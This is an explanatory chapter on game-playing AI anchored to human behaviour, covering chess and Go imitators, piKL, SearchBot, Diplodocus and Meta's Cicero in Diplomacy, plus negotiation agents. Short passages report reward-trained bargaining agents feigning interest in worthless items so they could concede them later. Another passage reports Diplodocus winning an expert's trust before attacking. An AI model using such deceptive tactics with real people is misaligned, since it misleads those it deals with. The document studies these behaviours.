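Behavioural cloning copies people's mistakes along with their good moves. If one player in twenty overlooks a certain threat, a faithful copy overlooks it one time in twenty. Copies also miss things that the original players would have seen. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) cites Maia, a set of chess programs that each learned from roughly 10 million games between players of similar rating. The weakest versions seem to play better than the people they copy, because individual players' odd mistakes average out. But from one rating band to the next, the copies improve much less than the players do. The strongest version learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 and seems to play below their level, except in very fast games.

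That exception may arise because people have little time to look ahead in very fast games. Strong players usually work out what will happen after a move, while a model that only imitates them predicts the move without checking what follows. Go programs that only imitated top players had the same weakness, and reached no more than a mid-level expert standard online.

### Learning a convention from 20 observations

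Cloning also takes a lot of data. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, needed far less because they used observations only to choose between conventions and left the rest to self-play. Their learners maximize

expected score + λ Σ log π(s, a)

where the sum covers a few observed moves, each consisting of a situation s and the action a that someone took there. The sum rises as the policy π gives those actions more probability, and λ sets how much this counts.

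One test was a traffic game in which ten agents drive around a grid, gaining 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting each other. Over 20 training runs, ordinary self-play produced two conventions, driving on the left and on the right. A newcomer given just 20 observed moves, two from each agent in its future group, learned which side the group used and scored almost as well as if it had trained with them. An agent that learned only by copying the 20 moves drove badly.

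In a second test, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes that assign a different symbol to each landmark. Cloning was enough for the speaker, which had to learn only three symbols, but it failed badly for the listener, which also had to navigate to the landmark.

The third test was a hunting game in which two players get 5 points each for catching a stag together, or 1 point for collecting a plant alone. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt, because hunting scores poorly while the partner is still unreliable. Agents that were also given a moderate number of observations of hunters often did learn. Observations can therefore lead an agent to a convention that self-play alone would rarely find.

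In all three tests, the newcomer joined a group made up only of other programs. The method also assumes that the group already plays an equilibrium, which is unlikely for seven Diplomacy players with different levels of skill.

### SearchBot

SearchBot was the first agent to do well against people in seven-player Diplomacy. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, trained its imitation policy, which they call the *blueprint*, on 46,148 online games. They used only the orders of players with above-average ratings. On each turn, SearchBot takes three steps:

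1. It lists each player's most likely sets of orders according to the blueprint, usually five for every unit the player has.
2. It estimates where combinations of these orders would lead. To do this, it plays on for two or three turns as if everyone followed the blueprint, then applies a value function that also learned from human games.
3. It runs at least 256 rounds of regret matching to approximate an equilibrium of this one-turn game, and plays its own part.

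This small amount of planning greatly improved play. A lone blueprint agent scored 20.2% against six DipNets, and SearchBot scored far higher even when it considered only two sets of orders per player. Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses in the agents. For each agent, they played 35 games, each with one expert against six copies of the agent. The experts averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot, even though they played SearchBot last, when they had the most practice.

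SearchBot then played 116 anonymous games on webdiplomacy.net. It scored 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, where an average player would score 14.3%. It ranked 17th of 901 players under the site's rating system, which accounts for the strength of opponents.

SearchBot did much better with people than DORA. Both use regret matching to find an equilibrium, so the difference comes from how they learned the other parts of the planner. SearchBot's candidate orders, assumptions about later turns and estimates of who is winning all come from human games, whereas DORA learned these by playing against itself.

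Within the current turn, however, SearchBot's search does not factor in how rarely people choose a set of orders once that set is on the list. It also models the other six players as choosing in the same way. Jacob and colleagues found that this kind of search predicts human orders much less accurately than plain imitation does.

### Putting a price on unusual moves

Jacob and colleagues' solution, *piKL*, lets the planner choose an unusual move only if it gains enough to justify the departure from human play. The planner maximizes

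Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ D(π ‖ τ)

Q(a) is the expected score of action a, so the first term is the policy's average score. τ is the *anchor policy*, a behavioural clone that gives the probability of a person choosing each action. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

The divergence is zero if the agent plays exactly as people do and highest when it often does things people almost never do. Suppose people choose action A 10% of the time and action B 90% of the time. Always choosing B gives a divergence of log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, while always choosing A gives log(1/0.1), or about 2.30. The number λ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

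The best policy has a simple form. Suppose the planner moves a little probability from action b to action a. The objective changes in proportion to

[Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a))] − [Q(b) − λ log(π(b)/τ(b))]

At the best policy, no such move helps, so the expression in brackets must have the same value, c, for every action. Solving Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) = c for π(a) gives τ(a) exp((Q(a) − c)/λ). Since c is the same for every action, it only scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Therefore

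π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

The agent starts with the probability that a person would choose each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's expected score. If two actions have the same expected score, the agent chooses them in the same ratio as people do.

Suppose A has an expected score of 0.30 and B has 0.20. The odds of A against B are then (0.1/0.9) × exp(0.10/λ).

| λ | Odds of A against B | How often the agent plays A | Average score |
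| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.12 to 1 | 11% | 0.211 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 to 1 | 23% | 0.223 |
| 0.01 | 2,447 to 1 | 99.96% | 0.300 |

With λ at 1, the agent plays almost exactly like the people it learned from. With λ at 0.01, it nearly always takes the better action, even though only one person in ten would. In the middle row, where λ is 0.1, always playing A would average 0.30, but the penalty of 0.1 × 2.30 would reduce that to 0.07. Copying people exactly gives 0.21 with no penalty. Playing A 23% of the time gives about 0.216 after the penalty, which is the highest score possible.

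In Diplomacy, the expected score of an action depends on what the other players do, so the planner has to work out everyone's policy together. Jacob and colleagues did this by adding the penalty to hedge, the no-regret method described earlier. On each round, every player uses

π(a) ∝ exp((Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ))

where Q(a) is now the action's average score over the rounds so far and κ is hedge's temperature, which shrinks towards zero. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary hedge. As κ shrinks, the rule approaches τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ). With any number of players, the agent's final divergence from the anchor can't exceed a limit proportional to 1/λ. This says nothing about how well the agent will score, but it does limit how strange its play can become.

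### Stronger and still human-like

Many chess and Go programs already had a similar penalty built in because they use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores promising sequences of moves and favours those that a policy network rates as likely. Other researchers had shown that this roughly amounts to maximizing the score with a KL penalty. Jacob and colleagues therefore only had to use a network trained on human games and adjust how strongly the search favoured that network's likely moves. Adding search raised the strongest Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves from 53.2% to 54.3%, and that of a Go imitator from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small but well above the standard error of about 0.1 points. With some settings, the search also won more than 90% of games against the network alone. These results fit the explanation that people plan, so a model that plans a little predicts them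 better.

In no-press Diplomacy, piKL with λ at 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. With λ at 0.001, it slightly outscored search without a penalty and predicted human orders better. A small penalty for departing from human play therefore made the agent slightly stronger. This makes sense because an order supporting another player's unit works only if the planner has correctly guessed that unit's move.

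But the gain in strength was modest. In games with players drawn at random from a pool of eight programs, piKL averaged 32.9% and the same search without a penalty averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. piKL also didn't clearly predict people better than imitation alone, although it did in chess and Go.

Anchoring a planner to human data helps only with actions that the planner considers. *AssistanceZero* (2025) used piKL with tree search to simulate the people an AI assistant would help. The paper notes that the simulated person never takes an action that the search hasn't tried, so the model can give zero probability to an action that a real person might take. The researchers had to modify the policy so that every action kept some probability.

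### Predicting ordinary players while playing better

A single λ determines both how the agent expects others to play and how it plays itself. The earlier north-or-south game, in which people go north 90% of the time, shows why these two uses can conflict.

- *With λ at 1*, two copies of the planner can't settle on south. Even if one were certain that the other would go south, it would still go north 77% of the time, so both would drift back to the human custom. But with people, the agent goes north only 95% of the time and throws away points on the rest.
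- *With λ at 0.1*, the agent practically always goes north with people, which is the best it can do. But two copies that somehow came to expect south would stay there, because each would go south 99.96% of the time.

An agent therefore does better if it predicts others with a high λ and chooses its own moves with a low one. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues built this into *DiL-piKL*, which replaces the single λ with a probability distribution. Each player draws a λ in every round of planning, so the calculation covers both players who stick closely to common habits and players who mainly pursue points. On most turns, their agent Diplodocus used four equally likely values: 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. When the calculation finished, it played the policy for 0.0001. The calculation treats Diplodocus itself as a player whose λ is unknown, because the other players don't know how it chooses its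 moves.

In the example with actions A and B, a player drawn from these four types would choose A about 81% of the time, versus 10% for a behavioural clone. Diplodocus therefore models people as choosing higher-scoring actions more often than a clone would, while still allowing for common human choices that score lower.

An alternative is to train a best response to the clone, but the resulting agent learns to rely on mistakes that the clone makes and people wouldn't. This approach would be ideal if the clone were a perfect model of people. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* describes a related problem in Hanabi, where a best-response agent may discover an odd action that happens to make the clone play slightly better, for no reason that would apply to a person. Human partners may find the action confusing, or decide that the agent makes no sense and quit.

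Gray and colleagues had already found that a best response to one policy can do badly against another. An agent that chose the best reply to the blueprint on each turn scored 69.3% against six blueprint agents, compared with 52.7% for SearchBot. The same agent scored only 11.1% against six SearchBots.

### Keeping the anchor during training

SearchBot and the first version of piKL planned with value functions learned from human games. These functions estimate how a game will end if everyone keeps playing like the people in those games, or like a model trained to imitate them. They can therefore misjudge positions that require accurate play, such as a defensive line that holds indefinitely if nobody makes a mistake.

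Bakhtin and colleagues wanted a value function that assumed strong players with human habits. They used DORA's training loop but made several changes:

- Training starts with networks that imitate people.
- DiL-piKL replaces regret matching as the way to solve each turn.
- The anchor policy and the distribution over λ stay fixed throughout, so copies of the agent can't gradually redefine what counts as normal play.
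- The policy network learns from players with different values of λ, so it continues to suggest ordinary human orders as well as stronger ones.
- The search for unlisted orders, which DORA needed, is gone. The researchers found that the human anchor already provided enough variety.

They call the whole method *RL-DiL-piKL* and used it to train two versions of Diplodocus. During training, each version used two equally likely values of λ, which were 0.0001 and 0.1 for Diplodocus-Low and 0.01 and 0.1 for Diplodocus-High.

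Diplodocus-High became much stronger during training, and its orders did not drift away from human ones as DORA's had. The training mattered more than planning with the anchor during a game. DiL-piKL gave little or no improvement over ordinary hedge when used with networks that had only imitated people.

The penalty also has to be large enough. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained policies to stand in for human Hanabi players, the policies with a penalty weight of 0 or 0.01 moved far from human play. Those with larger weights moved away at first and then came back. These weights aren't comparable with the values of λ in Diplomacy because they belong to a different training objective.

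### The Diplodocus tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus in a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Every game had six people and one agent. The players knew that one of their opponents was a program but not which one, and everyone was anonymous. The organizers paid people by the hour instead of by results, to discourage collusion. Players had five minutes per turn, and each game stopped at a random point from game year 1909 onwards.

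Four agents played 50 games each: the two versions of Diplodocus, a retrained DORA, and BRBot, which had trained as an approximate best response to a behavioural clone. The table ranks them among the 43 participants who played at least five games, using *Elo ratings* that account for the strength of the opponents and the country each player received. The margins are one standard error.

| Rank | Player | Elo | Average score | Games |
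| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| 2 | Person | 162 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| 4 | Person | 138 | 22% ± 9 | 7 |
| 5 | Person | 136 | 22% ± 3 | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The tournament doesn't settle whether Diplodocus plays better than the best people. The top-ranked person's average score was two points below Diplodocus-High's, with a standard error of six points. Two other people averaged more than either version of Diplodocus, but one (35%) played only two games and the other (29%) played only one. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude only that Diplodocus played at least as well as the experts in this group. They also report that the contractor running the tournament wrongly ended many of the first 80 or so games early.

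Diplodocus-High led BRBot by four points, with a standard error of nearly six, so the tournament can't show how much the anchor added. Its 14-point lead over DORA is much harder to attribute to chance. BRBot closed most of that gap by learning to respond to a clone of human players, so human data clearly helped.

Games among programs give better evidence for the anchor. Against opponents drawn from a fixed pool, Diplodocus-Low averaged 29%, Diplodocus-High 28% and BRBot 18%, each with a standard error of one point. But this comparison may favour Diplodocus, because five of the eight programs in the pool also planned with DiL-piKL.

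### What the experts saw

The three experts who criticized DORA's play also reviewed the other agents, without knowing which was which. Each expert saw seven games per agent, one for each country, and no two experts saw the same games. Two experts chose Diplodocus-Low as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with, and the third chose Diplodocus-High for both.

The experts disagreed sharply about the details. One called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional, while another called it very weak and thought it abandoned its own position for doubtful adventures. The first expert called Diplodocus-High "practical" and "boring" and thought it made little effort to cooperate, but the other two praised its cooperation, with reservations. Seven games per agent may be too few to judge an agent's style, and each expert judged a different set of games.

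The experts criticized how the agents chose allies. One noticed that Diplodocus-High kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined it, sometimes even to a player who was attacking it. Another thought Diplodocus-Low reconsidered its alliances every turn, so it sometimes undid its own work before an alliance could benefit it. The agents plan one turn at a time, which might explain this.

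BRBot seemed to offer friendship to everyone at once. One expert said this was no better than signalling nothing, especially since BRBot still attacked whenever it had the chance. It sometimes issued support orders that would have helped other players take its own centres. Such gestures may have worked on the clones it trained with, though nobody tested this explanation.

### A risky style of play

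*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about unexpected AI behaviour, gives a more detailed account, quoting Markus Zijlstra's memories of playing against Diplodocus. Zijlstra is an expert player who helped develop Cicero, the agent that negotiates in English.

In one game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres early on, which players usually take as an act of war. It then built two fleets, which Zijlstra read as a friendly sign, and repeatedly supported his units in place when they didn't need it. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. It had used the customary signals of no-press Diplomacy well enough to win an expert's trust, though the rules didn't require it to keep the alliance.

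Zijlstra also saw strategies that experienced players avoid. Germany usually relies on armies, but Diplodocus built mainly fleets and concentrated on Scandinavia. Fleets couldn't defend its western border, so the plan depended on France not attacking. Most French players didn't attack, because they saw no threat in a Germany made up of fleets. In another game, Diplodocus played England and gave up its entire homeland, and with it the ability to build new units. It later recaptured the homeland and finished in an extremely strong position.

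Human data did not limit Diplodocus to human strategies. An anchor penalizes unusual moves, but at the low λ that Diplodocus uses for its own moves, even a small expected gain can outweigh the penalty. The German plan also relied on what French players usually do, which helped it succeed.

As a result, when Zijlstra is attacked, he now tries to take areas that are easy to defend, such as Scandinavia or Iberia, instead of protecting his home centres first. He still won't play the full German opening. He suspects it would raise his average, but he hates the thought of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in. Dharna and colleagues see a general difference between training, which rewards a high average score, and people, who often give more weight to the worst that could happen. These are one player's recollections of memorable games, so they don't show how often Diplodocus played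 this way or how often it failed.

### How much human data does an anchor need?

Diplodocus's anchor learned from about 46,000 games, which few activities outside online gaming could supply. Driving research suggests that an anchor can sometimes work with far less. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for crashing or leaving the road. They added a KL penalty for departing from a behavioural clone trained on as little as 10 minutes of human driving. Self-play supplied the equivalent of about 63 years of driving.

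The researchers then placed each trained car among recordings of real traffic and counted the collisions it caused.

| Training | Human data | Trips with an at-fault collision | Trips with the car leaving the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
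| Imitation with fine-tuning | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data added little. The anchored cars also kept a greater distance and gave way at junctions. They took longer to arrive, averaging 64 time steps compared with 38, which was closer to how people drive. However, they left the road more often than cars trained by self-play alone, and their at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% in the 200 hardest scenarios.

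The clones drove much worse than the agents anchored to them, so an anchor doesn't have to be a good player. Self-play supplies the skill, and the anchor only has to indicate which of several workable habits people have, much as 20 observations did in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game.

This may not carry over to Diplomacy, where a few games would cover only a tiny share of the positions that need a convention. The recorded drivers also couldn't react to the simulated car by becoming annoyed with it, taking advantage of its caution or refusing to let it in, whereas a Diplomacy player can react in similar ways on every turn.

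## How does Cicero connect words to plans?

Diplodocus keeps its orders close to human habits, but it can't send messages. An agent that negotiates in English also has to keep its language close to what people use, and training it to get better deals can make its language less like theirs. Researchers ran into this problem in a simple bargaining game in 2017, five years before Meta presented Cicero, its full-press Diplomacy agent.

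### Books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) asked pairs of people to divide five to seven books, hats and balls by chatting online. Each person had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points. A hat might be worth 4 points to one person and nothing to the other. If the two failed to agree, or entered different deals at the end, both scored zero.

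The researchers collected 5,808 of these conversations and trained a small neural network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, averaging 4.7 points in negotiations with people, who averaged 5.8. The researchers then had the network practise negotiating with a copy of itself, with its score as the reward. When both copies kept learning, their language drifted away from English.

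The reward depends on the deal, not on the words used to reach it. If one copy starts asking for "balls" when it wants hats, and the other learns to hand over hats, both still get good deals, so training doesn't correct them. Self-play agents in Hanabi developed private codes in the same way, but the negotiating copies started with a shared human language and lost it.

Lewis and colleagues tried to keep the model's English understandable in two ways. They let only one of the two copies learn, so it had to keep using words that its partner, a model of human players, understood. They also made one update on human conversations after every four updates on rewards. The trained model still predicted human messages slightly less well than the pure imitator did, though this may partly reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

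Their other way of improving the agent left the language model unchanged and added planning:

1. The model writes 10 possible messages.
2. For each one, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides.
3. It averages the agent's scores from the simulated deals, giving less weight to deals that the two sides might not both enter.
4. The agent sends the message with the highest average.

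Lewis and colleagues call these simulations *dialogue rollouts*. The table shows the average score of each agent, followed by its partner's.

| Agent | With the imitation model | With people | Deals reached with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 5.4 – 5.5 | 4.7 – 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1 – 4.2 | 4.3 – 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 – 5.1 | 5.2 – 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 – 4.2 | 4.6 – 4.2 | 57.2% |

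The agent with both methods scored almost twice as much as the imitation model it bargained with. It also outscored people, but its average of 4.6 against them was no better than the imitation model's 4.7, because over 40% of its negotiations with people ended without a deal. It tended to repeat the same demand in different words. The imitation model usually gave in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

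The agents learned other habits from the reward. They sometimes wrote "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed people. The agents also pretended to want worthless items so they could concede them later, although nobody had programmed them to.

### Keeping the meaning as well as the grammar

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes *language drift* as a slow loss of grammar and meaning in agents that train only for success at a task. The remedy is to copy the agent, train the copy on the task for a while, have the original imitate what the copy writes, and then repeat the process.

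A simpler idea is to reward the agent for writing sentences that are likely under a language model. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports that this reduces drift somewhat but doesn't preserve meaning. An agent that says "balls" to mean hats would still earn the reward, because its sentences are good English. The reward therefore isn't enough for a negotiator, whose partner has to act on what the words mean.

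Language drift is a concern again with current language models, which often write out their reasoning before they answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that if training rewards only the final answer, the model's overall output can drift from human language without limit. Training on a fixed set of example texts limits the drift. Their proof concerns a model's reasoning, which no partner has to understand, so it doesn't apply directly to negotiation. But a partner that learns alongside the speaker does little to prevent drift, because it can adapt to the changing language.

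### Deciding what to say first

Another solution is to prevent reward training from changing the part of the agent that writes. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, tried this in the same bargaining game. Their agent first chooses one of 50 codes, each standing for a kind of message, and a second network turns the code into words. The codes come from training a model to predict how the conversation will continue and what deal will follow, so messages with different wording but the same effect tend to share a code. Reward training changes only how the agent chooses codes. This raised its scores while its language stayed human-like.

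The codes have no labels, so a developer can't easily tell what each one means. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used readable codes, such as "propose(price=50)", for haggling over goods listed on Craigslist. One part of the system converts the other side's message into a code, another chooses a code for the reply, and a third finds suitable wording in past human conversations. With this design, training on rewards no longer led to the ungrammatical or repetitive messages that earlier systems had written.

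Some newer systems keep this division of labour. In the freight negotiator described in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), fixed rules calculate every number and the language model only supplies the wording. Other systems go back to rewarding a language model directly for its deals. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a model trained this way progressed from naive bargaining to persuasion.

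A plan in Diplomacy may require two allies to coordinate orders for ten units, which a single price can't describe. Cicero therefore uses the orders themselves to link planning and writing.

### Learning to write like a Diplomacy player

Cicero has a language model that writes messages and a planner that chooses orders. The language model learns only by imitating people, so no reward for winning can distort its English.

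Bakhtin and colleagues obtained records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included messages, for a total of 12.9 million. The team took a 2.7-billion-parameter model already trained on internet text and trained it further to predict each message from the board, recent orders and the sender's conversations with all six other players.

The model's input also included the sender's rating on a scale from 1 to 5. During a game, Cicero always sets this to 5 so the model imitates roughly the top fifth of players. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar method for opening messages, which varied a lot in quality because there was no earlier conversation to continue. The researchers inserted two messages by expert players into the history as examples. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, reviewers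 preferred the messages written with these examples 73% of the time.

A model trained this way can sound like a good player and still propose moves that don't help Cicero or that the rules don't allow. The planner prevents much of this by giving the model an *intent*, a set of planned actions for Cicero and the player it is writing to. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) gives the example of Cicero playing France with a plan in which England supports its move into Burgundy. Given that plan, the model might ask England for that support.

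### What was this message trying to achieve?

To learn how intents relate to messages, the model needed an intent for every message in its training data. Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the orders its sender and recipient would most likely give, this turn and over the next few, if neither said anything more. Players hadn't recorded these intents, so the team had to infer them.

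The orders that players eventually gave are a poor guide. A player who promised support may have been lying, or may have changed plans after a later conversation. The team instead trained a separate model to predict orders from the board and the conversation, and took several steps to make its predictions match what each message proposed:

- *Leave out likely lies.* If a player lies, the victim may complain on the next turn. The team used a language model to estimate how likely a message such as "you lied to me last turn" would be, given what the players had said and done. They removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores from the training data.
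- *Stop at the message.* When labelling a message, the model sees nothing that players wrote afterwards, so later changes of plan can't affect the label.
- *Pretend that both sides agreed.* The team added an artificial message from each player, confirming that they had entered the orders. This made the model treat a proposal as settled.

The labels had to be accurate, because if intents often had nothing to do with their messages, the language model would have learned to ignore them. To check the labels, the team marked the orders that 194 messages referred to and counted how often the predicted intent contained those orders. A basic order-prediction model scored 77%. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages raised this to 87%, adding the artificial agreements raised it to 93%, and removing the likely lies raised it to 97%. The test was small, and the researchers marked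 the messages themselves.

### Choosing an intent during a game

Cicero fills its own half of the intent with the orders it currently plans to give. An ally who believes the resulting message can plan around those orders, which makes coordination easier. Cicero's messages therefore normally start from what it actually plans to do, but this doesn't guarantee that it keeps its word.

For the recipient's half, Cicero looks for orders that are plausible both as a move and as a topic of conversation. It uses two sets of probabilities, one from the planner and one from a model of the intents people tend to have at that point in a conversation. An option qualifies if its probability in each set is at least a tenth of the highest in that set. Cicero then picks the qualifying option that helps it most. It can therefore suggest a move that the other player hasn't thought of, but only if that player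 would have some reason to accept it.

The intent can change a message completely. In one test position where Cicero played England, it asked France for support when its intent was to convoy an army to Belgium, and offered France support when its intent was to help France take Belgium.

Two Diplomacy experts on the research team judged messages from three versions of the model in 126 positions, without knowing which version produced each message. These are the results before any filtering.

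| What the model saw | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Giving the model the board state did most to stop it from describing positions that didn't exist. Adding the intent did more to keep its messages consistent with the plan, cutting the share of inconsistent messages from 17% to 7%. "High quality" meant notably good compared with what an average person would write, so even the full model met that standard in little more than a third of cases. The experts also chose positions because they were interesting, which may have made them harder than usual.

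Better messages didn't lead to better results in simulated games. A single Cicero scored 32.0% against six agents that imitated people, while a version without intents or filters scored 35.5%. Brown and colleagues explain that the imitators responded mainly to the number of messages they received, which is higher without filters. These games therefore evidently couldn't show whether intents help with people.

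### Why the planner can't simply believe what it reads

Messages also affect Cicero's orders. Its anchor policy, the model of what people would do, uses the conversation as input, so an offer of support changes Cicero's prediction of what the other player will do.

An agent that followed this anchor alone would be easy to trick. In a test with the agent playing England, the imitation model gave a 94% probability to convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, though England had not agreed to this, and the probability of convoying it to Belgium rose to 85%. In the human games, players usually thanked each other for an agreement only when they had made one, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as evidence of a deal.

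Planning with piKL corrects this by weighing the anchor's probabilities against the expected score of each action. If convoying to Belgium would hurt England, the probability of that move falls again. The same calculation protects Cicero, which has no lie detector during play, from other players' lies. Cicero predicts that players will do what they said if people usually would in that situation, and adjusts the prediction if they would gain by doing otherwise.

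### Six private conversations

In no-press Diplomacy, every player sees the same information, so Diplodocus could plan for all seven players in one calculation. In the full-press game, players send private messages, and a single calculation would treat those messages as known to everyone. If Cicero, playing Italy, tells Austria that it will move to Venice, the calculation would let France prepare for the move as though it had read the message.

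Cicero therefore runs piKL separately with each of the other six players, using only what the two of them have said to each other. It goes through these steps:

1. *List the options.* Cicero draws 30 sets of orders for each player from the anchor policy and takes another 30 from a policy trained by self-play, which may suggest stronger moves. It keeps the 35 that the anchor considers most likely.
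2. *Plan in pairs.* It runs 256 rounds of piKL for itself and one other player. As in Diplodocus, each of them draws a new λ in every round, here from six values between 0.001 and 0.3 that Cicero adjusts to the position. The self-play policy fills in orders for the remaining five players.
3. *Combine the predictions.* Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of orders for the other six players and adjusts how much each one counts, to allow for deals that they may have made with each other.
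4. *Choose its own orders.* It picks the orders that do best against these combinations, with a small preference for orders that fit its conversations.

Cicero needs step 3 because it calculates the six predictions separately. Suppose France and Germany have secretly agreed that Germany will support a French attack on either the Ruhr or Munich, but Cicero doesn't know which. If it predicts each player's orders separately, the German support it predicts often won't match the French attack it predicts. The self-play policy can help because it predicts everyone's orders together and has learned that attacks and supports usually match.

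Cicero gives each combination a the weight

w(a) = P(a) / Π_j P_j(a_j)

where P(a) is the probability that the self-play policy gives to the whole combination. P_j(a_j) is the probability it gives to player j's part alone, and Π_j means multiplying these probabilities for all six players. The weight is above 1 if the orders occur together more often than they would by chance.

Suppose, for example, that the self-play policy assigns equal probability to the two targets and a 90% probability to Germany's support matching France's attack. Each of the two matching combinations then has a probability of 45%, compared with 25% if the players chose independently, so its weight is 0.45/0.25 = 1.8. Each mismatch has a weight of 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. Now suppose Cicero's conversation with France suggests an 80% probability that France will attack the Ruhr, while Germany has given no hint.

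| France attacks | Germany supports an attack on | Before weighting | Weight | After weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruhr | Ruhr | 40% | 1.8 | 72% |
| Ruhr | Munich | 40% | 0.2 | 8% |
| Munich | Ruhr | 10% | 0.2 | 2% |
| Munich | Munich | 10% | 1.8 | 18% |

Cicero uses what France said to infer part of a conversation it couldn't read, raising its estimate of the chance that Germany will support an attack on the Ruhr from 50% to 74%.

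In step 4, Cicero chooses the orders a that maximize

u(a) + λ log τ(a)

where u(a) is its expected final score and τ(a) is the probability that the anchor gives to those orders after reading the conversations. Here λ is only 0.003. In the Norway example, suppose Russia's false thanks left the anchor at 85% for Belgium and 10% for Norway. The difference in the second term would be 0.003 × log(0.85/0.10), or about 0.006. Cicero would still convoy to Norway if that raised its expected score by more than 0.6 percentage points. Consistency with its conversations therefore decides between orders of similar value but rarely outweighs a clear gain.

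### Training a value function without any talk

The planner needs estimates of what each position is worth when players can talk, because two neighbours are more dangerous if they can arrange a joint attack. But self-play takes an enormous number of games, and having a language model write all the conversations would have required far too much computation.

Bakhtin and colleagues avoided this by using the orders from human games, which already reflect what the players had said to each other. A network can learn from these orders that a French attack and German support for it tend to occur together, without access to the messages. The team trained a network to predict all seven players' orders jointly and used it as the anchor for self-play.

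The anchor in Diplodocus has a separate set of probabilities for each player. In Cicero's training, one anchor τ covers the whole combination of orders a, and the planner aims for

p(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Σ_i Q_i(a_i)/λ)

where Q_i(a_i) is player i's expected score from its own part of the combination. Combinations become more likely if they help the players who carry them out, but those that people rarely coordinate on start with a low probability. With 35 options for each of seven players there are about 64 billion combinations, so the team estimated the result from samples. The agents then played on from one of the sampled combinations, and the value function learned from the positions that followed.

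Brown and colleagues tested different value functions in an agent that played alone against six imitators that coordinated their orders. The agent scored 55% with Cicero's value function and 47% with one trained by the method used for Diplodocus, which assumes that players act independently. Against opponents that did act independently, it scored 22% with Cicero's value function and 26% with the other. Cicero's value function is therefore better suited to games in which players coordinate, as they do when they can talk.

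### Filtering the messages

Even with a good intent, the language model makes mistakes, and a single strange message can lose Cicero an ally. Cicero therefore writes several candidate messages and rejects those that fail a series of checks. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) had reported good results with people from a related design, in which a pretrained model writes the messages and reward training affects only which one is chosen.

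The first check filters out nonsense. The team damaged real messages, for example by swapping place names or having a weaker model fill in missing words, and trained 16 classifiers to tell the damaged messages from real ones. Some focus on typical weaknesses of language models, such as counting and the word "not". On 362 messages that experts had labelled, the classifiers together caught 83% of the nonsense. In live games they rejected 53% of the language model's messages. The messages that passed were only slightly shorter on average, although filters like these could favour bland messages such as "ok", which rarely contain errors.

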